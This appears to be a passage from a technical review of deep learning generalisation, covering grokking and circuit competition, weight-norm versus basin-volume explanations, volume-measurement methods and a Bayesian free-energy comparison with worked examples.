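Varma and colleagues' settings meet this theorem's conditions, including one on two averaging constants. The theorem therefore implies that with their usual decay strength of 1, no weight would end up larger than 1. It may not describe their networks exactly, because it leaves out a small constant that practical versions of AdamW add to the denominator.

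Penalising the Euclidean norm of the weights and limiting the largest weight can favour different circuits. Suppose one circuit uses 100 weights of 0.5 and another uses 4 weights of 2 to produce the same logits. The first has a norm of 5 and the second has a norm of 4, so a penalty on the squared norm favours the second, while a limit on the largest weight favours the first.

The measured efficiencies show that AdamW's memorising solutions have larger Euclidean norms when there are more examples, but not that this norm determines which circuit AdamW learns. The decay test doesn't settle this either, because changing λ changes the limit for both circuits in the same way. The experiments therefore support a preference for small weights more firmly than a preference for a small Euclidean norm.

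### Semi-grokking and the toy model

The fourth experiment was a search for networks that settle on a mixture of the two circuits and so generalise only partly. Varma and colleagues call this semi-grokking. It is hard to produce because grokking takes much longer on smaller datasets and the critical dataset size varies with the random start.

The group trained 200 networks, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. These sizes were somewhat above the group's estimate of the typical critical size, and the group relied on chance to match the two circuits in some of the networks.

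At least 6 of the 200 networks clearly showed partial generalisation at the end of training, and one of these reached a test accuracy of 83%. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. One network, trained on 1,532 examples, reached about 55% after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million before its norm suddenly dropped and its test accuracy rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent had found a more efficient generalising circuit that took longer to learn. They also guess that many of the semi-grokking networks would have generalised fully with more training.

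The toy model would probably predict that one algorithm remains here rather than a lasting mixture, as it does whenever κ, roughly the number of layers of weights, is 2 or more. Even in a one-layer transformer, information about an input number passes through at least four weight matrices: one that encodes the number, two in the attention layer and one that produces the logits. If attention stayed fixed, doubling all four would multiply that signal by 16, which suggests κ is at least 4.

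The ungrokking networks also formed mixtures. As the reduced dataset grew from 390 to 1,494 examples, the ratio of the generalising circuit's logit to the memorising circuit's logit rose smoothly over six orders of magnitude. In the toy model, if each memorised example adds the same amount to the squared norm, this rise would require a κ of about 1.8, just below the value at which mixtures disappear.

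This estimate is rough because the memorising circuit's share is hard to measure. Varma and colleagues didn't know how the networks memorise, so they counted as memorisation everything the Fourier waves couldn't account for. Both circuits raise the right answer's logit on the training examples, and the waves can pick up some of the memorising circuit's contribution. The method therefore tends to overstate the generalising circuit's share. In semi-grokking networks, it even attributed large negative logits to the memorising circuit for the right answers.

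Real networks may also depart from the toy model's assumptions. The measured norms and logits didn't appear to follow its fixed power rule, and a real network could compute some sums by the general procedure and memorise others. Varma and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why test accuracy changes smoothly with dataset size in ungrokking. The observed mixtures therefore support the general idea that circuits compete more than they support the details of the toy model.

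### The effect of model size

Huang and colleagues studied how the boundary between memorising and generalising depends on a transformer's width (the length of the vectors it computes with). They used the same addition task and AdamW, trained on 2,000 to 4,000 examples, and averaged over 11 random starts. Networks of width 64 generalised almost perfectly from 3,000 examples, while networks of width 32 needed 4,000. Varma and colleagues used networks of width 128, some of which generalised from about half as many examples as the width-64 networks needed, although they trained theirs for millions of epochs.

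Average accuracy was intermediate over a range of about 1,000 examples below the training set size needed for near-perfect accuracy. Huang and colleagues call this semi-grokking and show one network that reached only partial accuracy. The averages are weaker evidence than that network, because an average of 50% could also mean that half the networks generalised fully and the rest not at all. Huang and colleagues also use "ungrokking" differently from Varma and colleagues, applying it to networks that memorised from the start and never generalised.

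Huang and colleagues combined the critical size with a second limit, the number of random answers that a network can memorise, which rises with width. They predicted that on a small dataset, widening the network should first help generalisation, then harm it, then help again. A very narrow network can't memorise all the examples, so it can reduce the loss further only by finding some general procedure. A somewhat wider network memorises them all. In a still wider network, the critical size falls below the size of the dataset, and the network generalises.

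With 2,600 examples, accuracy on unseen sums rose with width, fell to zero at widths between 24 and 40, then rose again. With 4,000 or 5,000 examples, the dip disappeared. As Huang and colleagues had predicted, the dip at 3,000 examples deepened when they gave the networks a harder task, (a + b)² modulo 113. Circuit competition therefore predicts effects of model size as well as dataset size. However, the inverse relation between width and critical dataset size is an observation, and the efficiency theory doesn't explain why extra width should help the generalising circuit more than the memorising one.

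Another result from Huang and colleagues is harder to explain by efficiency. They mixed 3,000 addition examples with at least as many subtraction examples that had random answers. Networks then generalised on addition only when they were about 1,570 times larger than those trained on addition alone. If the squared norms of separate circuits simply add up, memorising the subtraction answers increases the total by the same amount whichever way the network does addition, so it shouldn't affect which way the network learns. Huang and colleagues attribute the effect to limited capacity. Alternatively, the circuits may share weights, so a network that already memorises one table can memorise more answers with little increase in norm.

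Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, attribute the effect of model size to learning speed. They trained two-layer transformers on half of the entries in modular division tables and measured how long networks of the same size took to memorise an equal number of random answers. Small networks generalised without delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorise the whole training set. A consistent delay appeared at roughly the size where memorising became faster than generalising, although the two sizes differed systematically.

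From these timings, Song and Ye predicted that no size of network would grok consistently on tables modulo primes above about 168. For the primes 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tried showed a delay in all ten runs. This supports one part of Varma and colleagues' theory, that the generalising circuit is slower to learn. It provides little evidence about efficiency, because large enough networks generalised with or without a delay.

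### Training time and learning rate near the boundary

Some later papers use the critical size to mean the smallest dataset from which their networks generalised in the time available. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports a threshold in the share of the table needed by a network with about 12,000 parameters, and treats Varma and colleagues' critical size as the corresponding mechanism. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) place the threshold at 25% of the table, because their networks didn't generalise from that much data or less in 15,000 to 30,000 epochs. But a network that Varma and colleagues trained on 1,532 examples, only 12% of its table, generalised after about 18 million epochs. A threshold found in a short run may reflect how fast the network learns instead of the dataset size at which the circuits are equally efficient.

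Singh and colleagues also trained networks to imitate the output probabilities of a network that had already grokked. The imitating networks generalised from only 20% of a different table, even without weight decay, and their norms rose. Singh and colleagues take this as evidence against explanations based on weight decay and falling norms. The result shows that generalisation doesn't require the norm to fall. However, the grokked network's probabilities contain information that the answers alone don't, so the experiment doesn't show which circuit weight decay favours in ordinary training. Efficiency can also rise along with the norm if the logits grow enough.

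Tian's results in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) challenge the efficiency account more directly. Tian trained two-layer networks on 20% of the addition table modulo 127. The networks found Fourier solutions at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, but memorised at 0.005. Networks trained on tables of three sizes, with 15 random starts each, also generalised more often at small learning rates near the boundary. If efficiency alone decided the outcome, the learning rate should affect how soon a network reaches the favoured solution, but not which solution it reaches.

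Tian's explanation applies to networks with squared error. The output weights first fit the training data using whatever features the random hidden units happen to provide. The weights w of each hidden unit then change so as to increase an energy

E(w) = ½ ‖Yᵀσ(Xw)‖²

where X contains the training inputs, Y contains the answers with their average subtracted, and σ is the function that each unit applies to its input. The energy is high when the unit's activity is strongly related to the right answers. Tian fixes the length of w at 1, so the energy measures how much useful signal a unit produces from a given norm, which resembles efficiency.

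For units that square their input, Tian proves that when the modulus M is odd, every peak of this energy on the full addition table is a single Fourier wave. With high probability, these peaks survive on a random part of the table if it contains more than a constant times M log M examples. The required share of the table therefore falls in proportion to (log M)/M, so it is about 3.6 times smaller for M = 127 than for M = 23. The boundary in Tian's experiments followed this curve closely. Tian also proves that memorising solutions can take over, but only in the extreme case where all the training examples have the same answer.

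Near the boundary, generalising and memorising peaks can coexist. In the networks trained modulo 127, the memorising solutions had much higher energy. According to Tian, small steps kept the weights near a generalising peak, while large steps let them move to a higher memorising one. Ungrokking has a similar explanation, because removing examples changes the energy landscape and a network at a generalising peak can then move to a memorising one. Tian presents this as a foundation for the efficiency hypothesis, but in this account the outcome near the boundary depends on which peak the weights can reach as well as which is higher.

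## What is basin volume, and does it go with good generalisation?

Near the boundary in Tian's experiments, the algorithm a network ended up with depended partly on which solutions its weights could reach. The volume argument is that, in general, training mostly reaches the kind of solution that fills the most weight space. Testing this requires measuring volume, and the result depends heavily on the measure used.

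### Why volume needs a stated measure

The obvious definition of basin volume is the ordinary volume of all the weight settings whose training loss is below some threshold. With cross-entropy loss this is often infinite, because once a ReLU network without bias terms fits its training data, scaling up its weights keeps lowering the loss. This also holds for networks with nearly the same weights, so the low-loss region contains a cone that widens without end. Scherlis and Belrose found a simpler cause in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Several pixels were never used in the images on which they compared networks, so the weights attached to those pixels could take any value without changing the network's outputs on those images.

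Another difficulty is that, in a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number α and dividing the next layer's weights by α leaves the function unchanged. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko credit Dinh and colleagues (2017) with observing that this rescaling makes it possible to find arbitrarily sharp minima under many measures of flatness.

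A network with two positive weights, u and v, shows the problem. It multiplies its input by u and then by v, and the right answer requires uv = 1. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function. Adding 0.01 to v changes the product by 0.01 at the first setting and by 0.1 at the second, so the squared error has 100 times as much curvature in that direction at the second setting. The strip of settings whose product is within 0.1 of the right value also has infinite area, because it has an area of 0.46 between u = 1 and u = 10, another 0.46 between u = 10 and u = 100, and the same again for every further tenfold increase in u.

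Rescaling can also change the volume around a single solution. If the two layers have n₁ and n₂ weights, multiplying the first layer's weights by α and dividing the second's by α multiplies that volume by α to the power n₁ − n₂. In a network with 100 inputs, ten hidden units and one output, the layers have 1,000 and 10 weights. Doubling the first layer's weights and halving the second's makes the volume about 10²⁹⁸ times as large without changing what the network computes.

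Researchers therefore have to choose a measure that keeps the total finite. Some confine every weight to a fixed range, and others allow each weight only two values and count the settings. Scherlis and Belrose use the Gaussian distribution used to initialise the weights, so a region's volume is the probability that a newly initialised network falls inside it. A fixed range excludes large weights and a Gaussian gives them little probability, so both build some preference for small weights into the volume, which affects the comparison with the norm argument.

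### One basin, all solutions and starting points

Researchers use "volume" for several quantities that can differ greatly. One is the size of a single low-loss basin, such as the region around one trained network. Another is the total size of all the solutions with a given test accuracy, wherever they lie. Pakman and colleagues define the volume hypothesis by this total, and note that Fan and colleagues, like Scherlis and Belrose, focus on low-loss basins. If one memorising basin is a hundred times as large as each of a thousand generalising basins, the generalising basins together still have ten times its volume. For this reason, Fan and colleagues argue that finding a network in an unusually small basin doesn't refute the hypothesis.

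The basin of attraction is a different region, which contains all the starting points from which training arrives at a given solution. Most of those points may have a high loss. For example, a single weight might range from 0 to 10, with a low-loss stretch of length 0.1 around 2, another of length 1 around 9, and a ridge between them at 8. Gradient descent from a random starting point ends in the short stretch 80% of the time, even though the long one has ten times the low-loss volume.

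Scherlis and Belrose separate the effect of volume from the effect of training in a formula. For two low-loss regions A and B,

log [P(A) / P(B)] = log [μ(A) / μ(B)] + log [f(A) / f(B)]

P is the probability that training ends in a region, and μ is the region's volume under the starting distribution. The density f is P divided by μ, or how many times more likely training is to end in the region than initialisation is to start there. If region A has ten times the volume of region B, but B has 50 times the density of A, training ends in B five times as often as in A.

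In the strongest version of the volume hypothesis, the density depends only on the training loss, so only volume affects which of two equally good regions training is more likely to reach. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks. Within a basin, gradient descent shrinks the spread of the weights exponentially faster along steep directions than along shallow ones, so it doesn't sample the basin evenly. They defend weaker versions. In one, training reaches equally good basins in proportion to their volume, even if it samples unevenly within each. In another, the volume term is larger than the density term at the end of training. Measuring either term separately for a real network is hard, and most experiments measure only volume.

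### Guess-and-check

The most direct way to test whether total volume explains generalisation is to leave out gradient descent. In guess-and-check, an experimenter draws all the weights at random and repeats until the network fits the training data. The probability that the resulting network generalises equals the fraction of the volume of solutions (weight settings that fit the training data) taken up by those that generalise. If networks found this way do as well as trained ones, the architecture and the data are enough to explain generalisation.

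Chiang and colleagues reported that guess-and-check generalised about as well as gradient descent and improved as networks became wider. Peleg and Hein disputed both findings in 2024. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) compares the two sets of experiments. Peleg and Hein identified confounding factors in the earlier protocol. In their own experiments, guess-and-check generalised worse than gradient descent, and extra width improved only networks trained with gradient descent. According to Pakman and colleagues, Peleg and Hein argue that proper initialisation and normalisation of the loss explain away the earlier result.

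Peleg and Hein also found that deeper networks generalised worse under both methods. They treat this result cautiously because it conflicts with the usual finding that deeper networks generalise better.

Their tests had only two classes and at most 32 training examples, because guess-and-check soon needs too many guesses on anything larger. If random networks picked labels uniformly at random, fitting 32 examples would take about four billion guesses with two classes and 10³² with ten. Random networks tend to compute simple functions, so they can fit structured data in fewer guesses, but the number still grows too fast for ordinary training sets. The dispute is therefore about training sets so small that many different functions fit them.

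### Wang–Landau sampling

Physicists developed Wang–Landau sampling to measure quantities that vary over many orders of magnitude. It can estimate the volume of weight settings with each combination of training and test accuracy, without waiting for random guesses to find such settings. Pakman and colleagues apply it to networks with binary weights, each either +1 or −1. A network with N such weights has 2^N possible settings. They aim to find g(A, Q), the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q.

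The procedure starts with the same estimate of g for every pair of accuracies and a random setting of the weights. It then repeats these steps:

1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and compute the new accuracies, A′ and Q′.
2. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or always if that ratio is above 1. Otherwise keep the old weights.
3. Multiply the estimate of g for the current pair by a factor f, which starts at about 2.72, and record the visit.
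4. When every pair has had roughly the same number of visits, reset the visit counts, replace f by its square root and continue.

Suppose there are only two pairs of accuracies, one with 1,000 settings and the other with a single setting. At first the walk spends nearly all its time among the 1,000, so that pair's estimate keeps rising, which makes moves into the large group rarer. The walk visits the two pairs equally often only when their estimates reach the correct ratio of 1,000 to 1. Reducing f then removes the remaining error, and the run ends when f is extremely close to 1.

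Networks with continuous weights need a finite measure first. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, confined each weight to between −2/√W and 2/√W, where W is the width of the network, and found that other reasonable ranges gave qualitatively the same results. They report volumes as Boltzmann entropy, a term from physics:

S(L, A) = log (volume of the weight settings with training loss L and test accuracy A)

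The sampling determines entropy only up to an unknown constant, so only differences in entropy matter. A difference of 10 means that one group of settings has about 22,000 times the volume of the other. For each training loss, a randomly chosen solution would almost certainly have the test accuracy with the highest entropy, and solutions with this accuracy are called typical.

An earlier study, *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), applied the method to a small network that separates two spirals of points. Typical solutions with very low training loss had very high test accuracy, and this was more pronounced in deeper networks. Yang and colleagues extended the comparison to house prices, handwritten digits and a language model's predictions of the properties of polymers. For the larger networks, they replaced single random changes with simulated molecular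 motion, which moves all the weights at once.

A network with 362 weights fitted 250 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to a training loss of about 0.04. Typical solutions at that loss classified about 76% of the test images correctly, compared with 68% for networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a small batch of examples. Yang and colleagues checked this with an ordinary simulation of random motion at low temperature. Test accuracy slowly climbed toward 76%, even when they counted only moments with a training loss between 0.04 and 0.041. Typical solutions also did better than trained networks on house prices, but were only slightly better or about equal on the polymer task.

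Yang and colleagues call this the high-entropy advantage. It supports the claim that most of the volume belongs to solutions that generalise well. It also shows that SGD didn't sample these solutions in proportion to their volume, because its accuracy would then have matched the typical accuracy, and it was lower. The advantage shrank as networks became wider. On a regression version of the spiral task, it had disappeared at a width of 1,000, in a network with just over a million weights. That result fits proportional sampling better than the results from narrow networks do, although equal accuracy could have other causes.

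Pakman and colleagues found the opposite. They used gradient descent to train binary networks on 30, 300 or 600 images, and compared them with typical solutions that had no training errors. The table gives the results for their basic architecture, which has about 76,000 weights, on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. The last column is the typical solution's error rate divided by the error rate of the network trained with gradient descent.

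| Images | Training examples | Typical solution | Gradient descent | Lead (points) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

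Gradient descent's lead generally shrank with more data, but with a deeper network on MNIST it fell from 25.7 points to 8.3 and then rose to 12.6. The range of accuracies among solutions also narrowed as the training set grew. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture's bias matters more as the amount of data increases. They suggest that this reconciles the results of Peleg and Hein, who used tiny training sets, with those of Yang and colleagues, who used larger ones.

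The numbers support this only in part. A lead in percentage points tends to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy. On MNIST, the typical solution made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. By this ratio, training became more important with more examples. The ratio fell on Fashion-MNIST.

Training set size can't fully explain the conflicting results either. Yang and colleagues found an advantage for typical solutions with 250 MNIST images, and with only 40 points on the spiral task, whereas Pakman and colleagues found a clear disadvantage with 300 images. Their networks also differed in size, possible weight values and training method. Pakman and colleagues chose binary weights to make the estimate feasible, but some runs still took more than 600 hours. No experiment has yet varied only the dataset size in the kind of networks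 people ordinarily train, which have continuous weights.

### Width, depth and the volume hypothesis

Alexander and colleagues prove that the volume hypothesis can hold or fail within one family of networks. The task is to recover a hidden matrix from fewer measurements than it has entries, which is possible because the matrix, like Boursier and colleagues' table, has low rank. The network represents its guess as a product of weight matrices, sometimes with a nonlinear function between them. Its depth is the number of weight matrices, and its width is the size of the inner ones.

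As the network gets wider, guess-and-check becomes no better than drawing a random network and ignoring the data. Alexander and colleagues prove this for activation functions with σ(−x) = −σ(x), such as the linear function and tanh. With Gaussian weights, the two methods' probabilities of generalising differ by at most order 1/√k at width k.

The reason is clearest when each measurement gives one entry of the hidden matrix. Every entry of the guessed matrix is a sum over many random paths through the network. In a very wide network these sums behave like independent Gaussian numbers, so solutions that fit the measured entries have no tendency to get the others right. However, gradient descent from very small starting weights does recover the matrix in some of these cases. Alexander and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that guarantees this for two linear layers with suitable measurements.

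Depth has the opposite effect. Multiplying many random matrices stretches one direction much more than all the others, so the product comes close to having rank one. If the hidden matrix also has rank one, nearly every random product that fits suitable measurements is close to it. Alexander and colleagues prove that the probability of failure falls at least as fast as 1/d as the depth d grows. The theorem requires linear layers and a normalisation that keeps the product's size fixed.

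In experiments with five-by-five matrices and 15 measurements, guess-and-check did worse as width increased and better as depth increased, as the theorems predict. Gradient descent did well throughout with linear and tanh activations.

The width theorem fixes the tolerated training loss before the width grows, so it doesn't exclude good generalisation when the tolerance shrinks as the width increases. Both theorems also contain unspecified constants and give no definite result for networks that are only moderately wide or deep. Even so, they rule out any general claim that the solutions of an overparameterised network mostly generalise. They are also consistent with Peleg and Hein's conclusion that extra width needn't help guess-and-check. Pakman and colleagues, by contrast, found that doubling the width of one layer raised typical accuracy in most of their comparisons, often by about two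 points.

### Measuring the volume around one network

None of these methods can handle a large trained network. Scherlis and Belrose instead estimate its local volume, the size of the region around it in which its behaviour stays nearly the same. They improved a technique that W. Ronny Huang and colleagues had introduced in 2020. From the trained weights, the procedure moves in a random direction and searches for the distance r at which the network's output probabilities have changed by more than a set amount. Scherlis and Belrose measure this change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For ordinary volume in N dimensions, the estimate is

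V ≈ (volume of a ball of radius 1) × (average of r to the power N)

For a Gaussian measure, the procedure weights the points along each direction by their probability. It counts only points it can reach in a straight line without leaving the region.

The power N makes the average very hard to estimate. With 1,000 weights, a direction in which the region extends 10% farther contributes about 10⁴¹ times as much. Rare directions therefore account for almost all the volume, and a random sample usually misses them. To reduce this problem, Scherlis and Belrose sample flatter directions more often and correct for the uneven sampling. Their estimates are still likely to be too low, but the probability of overestimating by a factor of 10^m or more is at most 10^−m.

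The volumes are tiny. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, a random initialisation had an estimated one in 10^360,000,000 chance of behaving almost identically to the trained model. Local volume generally fell during training, which Scherlis and Belrose interpret as growing complexity, because a region with a smaller share of the starting distribution takes more bits to specify. Since volume tends to fall as a network trains, we can learn little about generalisation by comparing two networks' volumes unless they fit the training data about equally well.

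Scherlis and Belrose compared two image classifiers, each with 3.4 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. One trained normally. The other's loss also rewarded poor performance on a separate "poison" set. Both fitted the ordinary training images, but the poisoned network did worse on unseen ones. By the end of training its local volume was smaller, even when Scherlis and Belrose measured it only on ordinary training images, where the two networks behaved alike. Until about 30,000 steps, the poisoned network had the larger volume, probably because the extra task was slowing its learning. The order reversed when its losses on the validation and poison sets separated.

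This supports a link between local volume and generalisation, but only for a bad solution that the experimenters deliberately produced, so it doesn't establish that bad solutions in general have small volumes. Both figures are lower bounds of unknown accuracy, although their ranking was the same with and without the improved sampling.

### More data and smaller basins

Fan and colleagues made the reverse comparison, using networks that generalise better than those training normally finds. A classifier trained on all 60,000 MNIST training images usually also fits any 60 of them, so it is one of the solutions available to a network trained on those 60 alone. It gets about 98% of the test images right, compared with about 68% for a network trained on 60. They measured both networks' basins using the loss on the small training set, and the network that generalised better had the smaller basin.

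The same happened on CIFAR-10 and other image datasets. In these comparisons, larger basins generalised worse, but training still found them. With a training set of only 60 images, poor solutions can occupy large regions. The results support the idea that volume influences which solution training finds, but contradict the idea that a large basin guarantees good generalisation.

More data changes the comparison because nearly all basins shrink as the training set grows. A basin that generalises badly shrinks quickly once the new examples expose its errors, and a basin that was relatively small can then become the largest. Across three orders of magnitude in the number of examples D, the largest distance that Fan and colleagues could move before leaving the basin followed an approximate power law,

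r_max ∝ D^α

where α was about −0.18 for a simple network on MNIST. Ten times as many examples therefore shortened the distance by about a third. In a network with 1,000 weights, that would reduce the volume by more than 180 orders of magnitude. The law compares a different trained network at each dataset size, so it doesn't describe how any one basin shrinks.

Mislabelled examples shrank the basins more than the same number of correctly labelled ones. On MNIST, adding mislabelled examples equal to about 3% of the original training set was enough to shrink the basins noticeably. Most small basins therefore seem to generalise badly, and those that generalise very well are rare exceptions. When Fan and colleagues kept the training set fixed and varied the batch size, networks in larger basins tended to generalise better. The relation between volume and generalisation thus depends on where the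 solutions come from. It can be positive among solutions that different versions of an optimiser find on one dataset, but it is negative for solutions from a larger dataset.

The pattern for images didn't always hold on modular arithmetic or on a task with points arranged in a spiral, where training on larger datasets sometimes ended in basins smaller than those of other available solutions. Fan and colleagues suggest that there could be so many small basins that together they have more volume than the large ones, but they didn't count the basins, so this is untested. The differences were also about as large as the variation between random starts.

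### The local learning coefficient

Local volume depends on how much additional loss one tolerates. The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes this dependence. If V(ε) is the volume of the weight settings near a solution whose loss exceeds the solution's own by at most ε, then for small ε

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ

The exponent λ is the LLC and c is a constant. Halving the tolerance multiplies the volume by 2^−λ, so a solution with a lower LLC loses volume more slowly. If the loss curves upward like a parabola in every direction, λ is half the number of weights. Flatter directions reduce λ. The LLC comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which many settings of the weights behave alike.

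Two valleys in the loss over two weights, x and y, show the difference between a low LLC and a large volume. In valley A the loss is (x² + y²)/100. The region within tolerance ε is a disc of area 314ε, so the LLC, λ, is 1. In valley B the loss is x² + y⁴, which is much flatter along y near the bottom. The area is about 3.5·ε^(3/4), so λ is 3/4.

| Tolerated loss ε | Area of valley A (λ = 1) | Area of valley B (λ = 3/4) |
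|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 3.1 | 0.11 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻¹² | 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ |

At a tolerance of 0.01, valley A is 28 times as large as valley B, despite its higher LLC. Valley B is larger only at tolerances below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. The constant c may also differ between two solutions, so we can't tell from the LLC alone which has more volume at the losses a real network reaches.

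Researchers usually estimate the LLC by running a noisy form of gradient descent around a trained solution, which takes many passes through the data. According to Scherlis and Belrose, the values for real networks fall below half the number of weights, so the loss around a solution is flatter than a simple bowl in many directions. Their own measurements gave half the number of weights at small tolerances. They suspect this is because they measured changes in output instead of loss, or because their Gaussian measure limits how far flat directions extend. An LLC and a local volume for the same network may therefore describe different regions.

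### Does volume explain generalisation?

Pakman and colleagues object that the volume hypothesis restates what it sets out to explain. The architecture and the training data determine how much of the solutions' volume each function takes up, but whether a function generalises also depends on the inputs and answers outside the training set. Suppose solutions that compute one function fill 99% of the volume, and solutions that compute another fill the remaining 1%. Generalising solutions then fill 99% of the volume if the first function gives the right answers on new inputs, but only 1% if the second does, even though the network and its training data are the same in both cases.

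They regard simplicity bias as more basic than basin volume. Many weight settings compute the same function, and simple functions have far more settings than complicated ones. Pakman and colleagues cite evidence that a function's share of weight space falls roughly exponentially with the length of its shortest description. When the right function is simple, generalising solutions therefore have a large volume.

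This also explains how a function can be learnable even if it fills only a tiny share of weight space. If the right function fills a fraction p, guess-and-check needs about 1/p draws on average to find it. Guess-and-check therefore behaves roughly as if it were choosing among 1/p possible functions, so the number of training examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. A function that fills one part in 10³⁰ needs about twice as many examples as one that fills one part in 10¹⁵.

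The objection is persuasive against volume as a complete explanation, because volume alone doesn't explain why an architecture gives more volume to some functions than to others. Alexander and colleagues give a reason for deep matrix products. Multiplication pushes the products toward rank one, which helps only because the hidden matrix also has rank one. But the objection doesn't refute the separate claim that training selects solutions roughly in proportion to their volume. That claim could be false even in a network with a strong simplicity bias, and comparing trained networks with typical solutions can test it.

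## When do norm and volume predict different things?

Even if training selected solutions in proportion to their volume, weight decay would still affect the outcome by making large weights less likely. If training behaves like Bayesian sampling, we can use a formula from Bayesian statistics that includes both effects to calculate when small weights and large volume favour different solutions.

### A formula with both terms

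A Bayesian calculation starts from a prior, a probability distribution over weight settings that doesn't depend on the training data. It multiplies each setting's prior by the probability which that setting gives to the right answers on the training data. After rescaling so that the total is 1, the result is the posterior. With cross-entropy loss, a network with mean training loss L gives n right answers a joint probability of e^(−nL), so

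posterior ∝ e^(−nL) × prior

Suppose the prior for each weight is a Gaussian centred on zero with variance σ². The prior for the whole network is then proportional to e^(−norm²/(2σ²)), and the most probable setting is the one that minimises

L + norm²/(2nσ²)

This is the training loss plus weight decay, with α = 1/(nσ²). A penalty on the squared norm (an L2 penalty) is therefore equivalent to a Gaussian prior. The equivalence doesn't hold for AdamW, where decay limits the largest weight instead.

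A fixed prior and a fixed α have different effects as the dataset grows. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, divide the logarithm of the prior equally among the N examples, so its effect on the mean loss fades as N increases. Keeping α fixed as N increases in effect narrows the prior. With α = 0.001, the prior's variance σ² is 1 for 1,000 examples and 0.1 for 10,000.

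A large region of fairly good settings can have more posterior probability than a small region around the best one. The free energy of a region is minus the logarithm of its total posterior weight, so a lower free energy means a more probable region. Settings contribute much to this total only if their loss is within about 1/n of the region's minimum. Their volume is roughly c·n^(−λ), where λ is the LLC, the rate at which volume shrinks with the tolerated loss. Minus the logarithm of this volume is λ log n plus a constant, which gives

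free energy ≈ nL + λ log n + constant

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, use this formula to estimate LLCs. *Patterning* (2026) puts the volume argument in the same terms: among solutions with equal loss, the LLC determines which algorithm the posterior favours. But this holds only when n is large enough for the constant not to matter. The constant includes the prior, and therefore the norm. Written out for solutions that fit the data equally well, the free energy is roughly

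- norm²/(2σ²) + λ log n, if the prior is fixed
- n·(α/2)·norm² + λ log n, if α is fixed

Scherlis and Belrose derive a similar sum without assuming that n is large. They calculate how much information it takes to specify a low-loss region, given the Gaussian distribution of starting weights. If every weight has the same starting variance σ², this information equals the region's average squared norm divided by 2σ², minus the logarithm of its ordinary volume, plus a constant. A region therefore takes less information to specify if its weights are smaller or its volume is larger.

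*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) compared the formula with samples from the posterior of a tiny network. The network's task is to compress six numbers into two and then reconstruct them. It gives each number a direction in the two-dimensional space, and in the solutions studied, these directions form regular polygons. The pentagon, which leaves out one number, has a loss of 0.069 and an LLC of 7, while the hexagon has a loss of 0.048 and an LLC of 8.5. The formula predicted that the posterior would shift from the pentagon to the hexagon near n = 600, and in the samples it shifted between 600 and 700.

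The norm mattered even here, because Chen and colleagues used a fixed Gaussian prior with a variance of 1. From the polygon sizes they report, the hexagon's squared norm is about 5.5 higher than the pentagon's, which adds 2.8 to its free energy. Loss and LLC alone would put the shift from pentagon to hexagon near n = 450, and including the norm moves it to about 600. In this network, small weights and large volume both favour the pentagon, and only the lower loss favours the hexagon.

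### An invented example

The two terms can also favour different solutions. Suppose two solutions fit the training data equally well. Solution A has a squared norm of 900 and an LLC of 200. Solution B has a squared norm of 1,100 and an LLC of 100. With α fixed at 0.001, the norm term favours A by 0.1n and the volume term favours B by 100 log n.

| Training examples | Norm term favours A by | Volume term favours B by | More probable |
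|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 691 | B |
| 9,100 | 910 | 912 | About equal |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 921 | A |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,151 | A |

The preference flips near 9,100 examples because n grows faster than log n. With a fixed prior of variance 1, the norm term favours A by 100 at every dataset size, but B is more probable for every n above 2. The formula is unreliable when n is that small, but the contrast remains at realistic dataset sizes. More data increases the relative importance of the norm if α is fixed and reduces it if the prior is fixed.

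When α is fixed, adding the two terms is only a heuristic, because the penalty changes the loss landscape. If the training loss is flat in some direction, weight decay gives the total loss upward curvature in that direction, and the range over which the weights can move shrinks as 1/√(nα). The direction therefore adds to the LLC of the total loss but not to the LLC of the training loss.

We can calculate the size of this error by assuming that B has 200 more flat directions than A, which would explain the difference of 100 in LLC, and that the loss has a curvature of 1 in all the other directions. Each additional flat direction then gives B an advantage of ½ log(1/α), or about 3.5. B's total advantage stays at 691 instead of growing with log n, so the preference flips near n = 6,900. The heuristic predicts the correct direction of the change, but the value of n it gives for the flip is off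 by about a third.

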